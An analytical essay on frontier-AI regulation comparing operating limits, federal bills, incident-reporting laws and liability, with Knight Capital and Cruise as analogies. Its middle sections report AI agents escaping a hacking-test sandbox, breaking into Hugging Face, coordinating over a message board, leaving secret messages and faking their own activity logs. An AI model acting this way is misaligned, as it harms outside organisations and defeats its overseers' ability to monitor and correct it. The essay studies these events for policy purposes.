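Engineers know roughly what pressure a reactor vessel can withstand, and the safety limit on coolant pressure is 110% of the vessel's design pressure. AI developers have no equivalent measure, but the conditions on reactor equipment would be easier to copy. A licence could forbid a developer to run any agent unless its network block and activity monitor are working, and require the developer to suspend its agents within minutes if either fails. An inspector could check compliance without knowing how dangerous the model is.

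### The market access rule and Knight Capital

In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) combined automatic limits with a signed assurance in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. The broker must run controls that automatically reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

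The rule is less strict than a nuclear licence because the broker chooses its own thresholds and the controls need only be "reasonably designed". But once the broker sets a threshold, software must enforce it on every order, even if the trader is confident and the market is moving fast.

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, broke the rule on August 1, 2012. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Orders meant for the new software switched on the old function, which kept sending orders to the market even after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working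 servers, which spread the fault to them.

Knight lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order, and its positions reached about $6.65 billion. Before the market opened, the system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC also faulted the chief executive's certificate for not attesting that the controls met the rule.

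The Knight case is stronger evidence about how to build a limit than about whether limits work better than plans, since the rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. A working cap on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders early that morning, whatever had gone wrong on the eighth server. An annual certificate could not have done so, even if the chief executive had worded it properly. For AI agents, the comparable choice is between a network that blocks a forbidden connection and an instruction telling the agent not to make one.

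The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight had a strong reason to want a working cap and still didn't have one, so fear of loss is not always enough to make a company careful. Supporters of limits can fairly cite this against leaving safety to self-interest, but it also counts against their hope that penalties will secure compliance.

### Standards and blocking powers in four federal proposals

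Congress had not passed any of these limits for frontier models by early December 2026, but it had stronger proposals than before. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Three House members released the text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her July FRONTIER Act.

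The table compares these with a draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards for models | Binding, set by the government | Approval required before release | No binding federal standards | None, and the Commerce Department could not set any |
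| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Overridden where they govern frontier AI |

A government that can block models but has no standard must argue each case from scratch, and developers have to guess what it will accept. If it has a standard but can't block models, it can only punish developers after a release. The SAFE AI Act would provide both a standard and the power to block models, which is partly why Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills in Congress. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for some unintended acts of their models.

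The bill's sponsors say they want to stop relying on companies' word. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Celeste Maloy, so far the bill's only Republican backer, said that companies should show they have done the necessary preparation before their systems are widely used. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

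The MONITOR Act goes furthest in shifting the burden of proof to the developer because it is a licensing system. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version would have had officials set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. It would also have required the largest developers to hire independent verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a loose test of adequacy, since two honest verifiers could weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of disaster very differently.

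Anthropic's draft would make a model much harder to block. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous, and the court would give no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The threshold is also high, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

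The draft responds to a reasonable worry, even if the remedy goes too far. Hashim thinks it comes from a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted and that now wants protection. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language overriding state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

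OpenAI has also proposed a federal law that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the proposal would write the plan-based laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and strengthen CAISI as the government's evaluator.

### ARI's rising floor and 72-hour order

ARI's blueprint keeps the safety plan but doesn't let the developer decide how strict it must be. The plan must cover five risks: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; offensive hacking; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the developer must explain how it tests the model, why those tests are enough, and at what results it will act. Government examiners check the plan against a federal minimum.

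The regulator would revise this minimum on a regular cycle, using developers' published practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research. It could change the required methods but never lower the public's safety margin from the previous cycle. For instance, it could replace a month of expert testing with a new automated test that caught more dangerous behavior, but it could not accept a weaker test because a competitor abroad had released a model without one. The regulator could add risks to the list, but only Congress could remove them.

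The rule against lowering standards would protect them from lobbying during a race between companies. But if officials overestimated a danger and set a margin too high in the first cycle, they might have to leave it there until Congress acted. They would also need a way to compare safety margins across different tests.

ARI proposes an emergency order for dangers that the standards had missed. Senior officials named in the statute could use it to halt development, internal use or release, require particular safeguards, or recall a model already in service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court missed a fixed deadline. To win, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

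The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed much longer orders. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations carried penalties of up to $10 million a day.

These proposals differ over who must go to court and whether the government can stop a model before a court rules. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must win in court first. ARI would let the government stop the model first but require it to go to court within three days. July's FRONTIER Act also let the government act first, but left the developer to bring the challenge. If an agent is spreading through hospital networks on a Friday night, the government needs to act before a judge can review the case. But if an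 official has misread a test result, the developer's model may be stopped for a weekend under ARI's scheme and several weeks under FRONTIER's, unless the developer wins its hearing sooner.

### Releases held back on unpublished criteria

The US government has been restricting frontier models without any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House then wrote to ask which legal powers, technical evaluations and evidence the department had relied on. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) quotes their concern that the controls could substantially restrict the models' use even inside the United States.

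Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of CNBC's story). ARI describes the government as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

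The reviews are officially voluntary. President Trump established them by executive order in early June, and the White House finalized a testing framework in August. It had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later in September, the White House also wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

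The public part of federal policy, the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is much softer. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it relies on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

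In 2026 the practical alternative to operating limits was often a phone call from the government, though many opponents of limits assume the alternative is to leave release decisions to developers. With a published limit, a developer would at least know what it had to fix. With an unpublished one, the developer has nothing to design toward, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the current approach.

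### Stale limits, large firms and arbitrary power

To keep its standards from going out of date, ARI would have the regulator review them regularly and would end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The regulator would also revise the computing threshold as training became more efficient. Nuclear operators can similarly apply to amend their technical specifications when equipment or analysis improves.

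Review cycles help only if they keep pace with AI development. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is long enough for developers to release several generations of models. ARI's emergency order is meant to cover dangers that appear between reviews, but a regulator that used it often would be relying on emergency powers for routine regulation. Limits on results, such as a ban on entering computers without permission, should need less revision than limits on methods, such as a required test that may be obsolete within a year. Anthropic's draft has no review cycle, so only Congress could strengthen its rules.

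Opponents also fear that strict rules will protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams. ARI would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. July's FRONTIER Act reserved its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. A university laboratory or a start-up that builds on another developer's model would be unlikely to meet either set of thresholds. A company just above a threshold might have a stronger objection, because it would face the same duties as rivals many times its size.

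The unpublished system may favor large firms even more. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework, and that the companies that had read the rules were large. A small developer can hire a consultant to help it meet a published standard, but it can't easily build a relationship with the White House.

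The fear of arbitrary power is harder to answer. An official who can halt a product worth billions can also threaten to halt it, and the company may change its politics or prices in response without any public order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" in California's recommendations and "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act's outline are matters of judgment, with no stated measurement. Without one, an AI developer can't dispute a shutdown the way a nuclear operator can, by pointing to a gauge.

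ARI relies here on judges, narrow statutory grounds, and a short list of officials who may sign an order. July's FRONTIER Act added written findings, conditions for lifting each order, and reports to Congress. It also made its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, which would have closed off some of the informal pressure seen that summer. Judicial review is useful only when officials issue a formal order and give reasons, since a court can't review a request that a company quietly obeys. Judges may also defer to officials who cite national security, especially on technical evidence the judges can't assess. ARI lets an order lapse if the court is slow, which limits the damage from a mistaken order but would also release a dangerous model.

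## Incident reporting and the breach that fell outside it

Safety plans and operating limits both rely on somebody foreseeing the danger, either the developer who writes the plan or the official who sets the limit. Supporters of incident response expect both to miss some dangers, so they want regulators to hear about failures early, limit the damage, and use what they learn to correct the rules.

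Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broad version of this argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, careful work by a few leading developers can't protect everyone, because somebody else can run a similar model with fewer safeguards. They want society to rely on many defenses, including but not limited to alignment (making models behave as people intend). They consider resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected defense. They accept that slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but criticize treating it as the main way to keep society safe.

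In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device, and that changed its strategy as it spread. Developers can't switch off models that other people have downloaded. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) find the worm more concerning than that summer's escapes from company test environments. They add that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were built to work in unconstrained environments. They therefore want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

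Resilience involves much more than regulation. A hospital that keeps offline backups is more resilient whether or not any law mentions AI. But people can prepare only for failures they know about, and the developer may be the only one who knows. Resilience is also little help against irreversible harm, so it can't replace prevention.

### What a reporting duty needs

A reporting duty has a trigger, a deadline, required content and a recipient, and the recipient needs some power to act. A flaw in one part can make the others useless. Suppose a city requires restaurants to report food poisoning within an hour, on a detailed form, to an inspector who can close the kitchen, but only after more than fifty customers have died. A restaurant would not have to report an outbreak that made forty people sick and killed none.

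| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", which has four categories | Same definition | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
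| Content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Power to act | Review reports and pass them on; the Attorney General can seek a penalty | Make further rules; the Attorney General can seek a penalty | Demand documents, test the model, and order restrictions or a recall |

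Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois uses the same trigger as California and New York. New York's trigger was once broader. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version of the state's law covered incidents including the theft or escape of model weights and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". New York adopted California's definition in March 2026 but kept its own shorter deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts among the marked differences between the two states' laws.

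Under the European Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must also report the chain of events, analyze the root cause and send updates until it has resolved the incident. A developer could meet the American requirements in one paragraph. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a New York report needs only the four items in the table, and Arnold and Llerena say the existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

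The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's emergency office to review the incident reports developers send, and lets it forward them to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The act gives the office no power to demand more facts or to stop a model. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office doesn't have to review their reports. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the act fines only large ones ($1 million) for failing to do so.

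The European Commission has much stronger powers, but it could not use them until August 2026, a few weeks after the event that tested the American laws.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and put the models in an isolated environment without access to the open internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

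Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the breach. The intrusion also reached accounts on several other online services. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

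Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. This supports the case for resilience, since the victim's defenses worked while the developer's were failing, though a smaller company with no security team might not have noticed the intrusion.

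OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. The episode's best evidence for sharing incident reports is that OpenAI's disclosure helped other companies find failures they had missed. However, no law had required that disclosure, and another company might have kept quiet. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, which the company had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May.

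Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments for such failures and argues that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. If so, incident reports would help other developers check for the same faults. But a faulty environment explains only how OpenAI's models got out, not why they then attacked another company.

OpenAI also let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach. Their report, published in late August, covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Arnold and Llerena had already listed questions that officials would want answered, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach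 and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, but an investigation on OpenAI's terms was unlikely to answer them.

### The four categories applied to the breach

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition all three laws share and concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the breach.

One category covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. The breach fell outside this category because the models broke into somebody else's computers and nobody was hurt.

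The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The breach was the type of event that could qualify, an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control. But the harm it caused was far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Under the act, loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the words, but that isn't enough. If the same agents had wiped a company's records and put it out of business without injuring anyone, that wouldn't have been enough either.

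The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", but no harm has to result.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the models might have deceived OpenAI, but at the time nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that the models deceived the company.

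The exception for evaluations probably doesn't protect OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to prove. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities make it potentially more dangerous, and that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from mass casualties. Someone could reply that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered is good evidence of a greater risk. The act doesn't define a material increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether there has been one.

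This makes the trigger a poor way to gather information. Officials may need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to send one only if the model did. The European trigger might have fit the breach better, because the Commission's non-binding guidelines cover some serious cybersecurity breaches. But OpenAI had not yet put one of the two models on the market.

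### California's defense of a narrow duty

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so he may not have considered the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make companies report every cybersecurity incident.

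A narrow reporting duty has some advantages. Large companies face attempted break-ins constantly, and an office that received a report on each one would struggle to spot the important ones. But in this case an AI company's own models attacked another company, and a legislature could require reports of such attacks without requiring reports of every minor security incident.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The thresholds make this hard to judge from outside, since a developer that sends no reports may have had no qualifying incidents or may have hidden one. The California Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary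 will presumably leave out the Hugging Face breach, because the office decided that it wasn't a critical safety incident.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to intervene, calling the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical". Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because the state would have had several ways to trigger the law.

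The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mostly supports him. It would have required a developer to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of them fit the breach well: a model autonomously doing something no user requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. This duty would have applied even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one, with no exception for evaluations.

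The word "increases" leaves some doubt about whether the escape would have counted as an incident under the bill. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or autonomous conduct. OpenAI could have argued that the escape revealed a risk of such harm but did not increase it. That argument seems weak, because hundreds of agents with their safety filters off were more dangerous on the open internet than in isolation.

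SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. The deadline might not have made much difference for the July attack, since OpenAI went public within days of tracing the breach to its own models. It could have mattered more in May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. If that activity qualified as an incident, the company would have had to tell the Attorney General even if it was not yet certain what had happened.

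The state would also have had more power to respond. The Attorney General could have read OpenAI's unredacted safety plan and, if the company had violated the law, asked a court for an injunction. For violations that harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a first violation involving one of those models could have brought a penalty of over $10 million.

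It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks companies would have had to take additional measures against loss of control. Before training a model, developers would have needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut it down. The bill also banned using models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted use only for training or reasonable evaluation. The models that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation, so the state would have had to argue that testing them in this way was unreasonable, or that OpenAI had failed in its general duty to take reasonable care.

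Newsom's spokesperson answered criticism of the veto by pointing out that the governor had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI requested such an update on August 21. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. They would also have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

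The proposed test would have covered the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to prove injury, deception or catastrophic risk. It would also have covered the retailer's agent that got into a supplier's price database by guessing, if the developer had been testing the agent at the time. But it would not cover an agent that deleted a company's files without exposing anything confidential.

Monitoring is important because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. Without a duty to monitor, a developer that keeps poor logs may never discover an incident or have to report one. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went back through its records.

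In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warns that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers but accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI said that tighter security for its own tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Since SB 53 doesn't cover most start-ups, the burden would fall mainly on OpenAI's closest competitors and on any smaller company that tried to join them.

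OpenAI's history gave people another reason for suspicion, since it had opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On August 3, more than two weeks before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request anyway, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

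California's legislature was in the last days of its session, and Politico reported that it might not have time to make the changes. SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted that September, deal with verifiers and auditors instead. The governor's November proposals were still only recommendations.

### A wider trigger and a lighter report

Arnold and Llerena would widen the trigger for reporting further than OpenAI proposed. They want developers to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. This includes unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They argue that because the present reports are short, a state can ask for them in many more cases and keep its narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

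This partly answers the emergency office's worry about too many reports, although staff would still have to read them. "Unexpected behavior" could also cover much of what happens in an AI laboratory. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the categories by regulation, adding new kinds of event and dropping familiar ones. New York's new office already has some rulemaking power, so it may be able to ask for fuller reports without new legislation.

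They would also relax some deadlines. In an emergency, a company's security staff should be stopping the attack rather than writing to officials, so the law could require a simple notice at first and a full report once the incident was over. Companies could include less urgent events in periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law requires a report only when a company carries out a risk assessment, it should also set a minimum for the assessment. Otherwise the company can avoid reporting by testing less.

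Arnold and Llerena also want reports to reach people who can use them. A state emergency office may have nobody who can judge whether an AI agent's behavior is alarming, while federal officials with the right expertise may never see the report. Some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about their internal use of models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn about an American developer's failure from the Commission.

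### Cruise's suspended permits

Even a prompt and detailed report achieves little if the recipient can't act on it. California has much more power over driverless cars, because a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run them on public roads. In 2023, a company testing such cars there had to report within ten days any collision that caused injury or property damage.

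On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her severely.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging only later, from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff, who knew about the dragging, had not mentioned it.

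On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect because it decided that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department didn't have to win a lawsuit first. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it had to satisfy the DMV before running them without one. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

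Cruise also paid $1.5 million to settle a federal regulator's complaint about incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. Those sums are similar to SB 53's maximum penalty and were trivial compared with the loss of Cruise's permits.

OpenAI needed no permit to train or test its models, so California had no permit to suspend after the Hugging Face breach. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation instead. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, but it chose what to stop and when to resume.

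The power to withdraw a permit can also make companies less candid, since an honest report may put them out of business. California reduced that temptation by making misrepresentation a ground for suspension, but this works only if officials can discover what a company omitted. In the Cruise case, they could check the company's report against another agency's account and a video recording. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators had to work with activity logs that the agents had partly faked.

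## The case for liability after harm

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions, including ones no official has thought of. Supporters of liability consider this its main advantage over safety plans, operating limits and reporting duties, which officials must read, judge or enforce. But a developer will take enough care only if it expects victims to sue and win, and expects to have enough money to pay them.

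### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than safety rules. Suppose a filter costs a factory $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of expected damage to its neighbors. If the factory must pay for all the damage, it will buy the filter, because doing so saves it $2 million. If the filter would prevent only $500,000 of damage, the factory won't buy it. Both choices leave society better off, and the government doesn't need to know any of these figures.

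Shavell gives two reasons to prefer liability. Firms usually know more than officials about the risks they create and the cost of reducing them. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after somebody suffers harm, whereas inspectors have to visit safe firms as well.

His two reasons to prefer regulation are that a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and that its victims may never sue. The victims may be scattered, discover the harm years later, or not know who caused it.

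Frontier developers do know more than officials, but they don't always know enough. OpenAI apparently didn't expect its models to break into Hugging Face. Liability also saves little on inspections, because the industry has so few leading companies. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, so it might have had nobody to sue if OpenAI had kept quiet.

Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together. He also thought that obeying the regulations should not automatically protect a firm from liability, because a firm with that protection would have no reason to do more than the regulations require.

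### Negligence, strict liability and a followed safety plan

In a negligence case, a developer can use its safety plan as evidence of care and show that it considered the danger, chose precautions and carried them out. The injured party can reply that the precautions were too weak, and a court may agree even if every other developer took the same ones. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

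Negligence law can therefore test whether a plan is adequate, which California's SB 53 does not do. A developer might follow its plan by asking its model fifty written questions about hacking. It could still lose a lawsuit brought by the supplier whose database the retailer's agent broke into, if a reasonable developer would have tested the model with a live network connection.

The supplier could also use the plan against the developer. If the developer promised live testing in the plan and its staff skipped it, that would be evidence of carelessness. This gives developers another reason to promise little, although a plan with almost no commitments is unlikely to help them in court.

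Under strict liability, following the plan is no defense, though it may still save the developer money by preventing accidents. Strict liability also affects how much risky work a developer does. Suppose a developer takes reasonable care in every hacking test but runs ten times as many tests as it needs. It would pay nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, but strict liability would make it pay for all of them, giving it a reason to run fewer tests. It may also drop useful work, because it would pay for all of the harm while much of the benefit went to other people.

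American courts already apply strict liability to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. They have not settled whether to treat frontier AI the same way. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat the supplier's claim for its $400,000 clean-up before a court considered how careful the developer had been.

### Why a $10 billion firm skips a $200 million precaution

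Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. That reduction is worth more than the precaution costs, so the developer should take it.

The developer has only $10 billion in assets, however, so it can lose no more than that, even if it causes $100 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million. It therefore skips the precaution, even if its managers estimate the risk perfectly. A firm would need $40 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

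A negligence rule gives the firm somewhat more reason to be careful, if courts judge care correctly. Skipping the precaution would be negligent, because the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents. A firm that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so it would avoid its whole expected liability of $100 million, which is 1% of its assets. But that saving is only half the cost of the precaution.

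These figures leave out the firm's reputation and its managers' consciences, either of which might lead the firm to take the precaution anyway. They also hold only if the firm believes the 1% estimate. A firm that thinks the danger is imaginary won't pay for the precaution under any liability rule.

### Insurance, punitive damages and prior limits

Compulsory insurance can give the firm a reason to guard against harm it could never pay for. If the law requires the firm to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium is about $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so spending $200 million on the precaution saves the firm $500 million in premiums.

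For this to work, the insurer must be able to check whether the firm has taken the precaution and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise insurance makes matters worse, because the firm pays the same premium however careless it is and the insurer pays for the accident. The insurer must also be able to pay $100 billion, and no industry has cover on that scale. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of insurance per site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Even that much cover would leave the precaution unprofitable.

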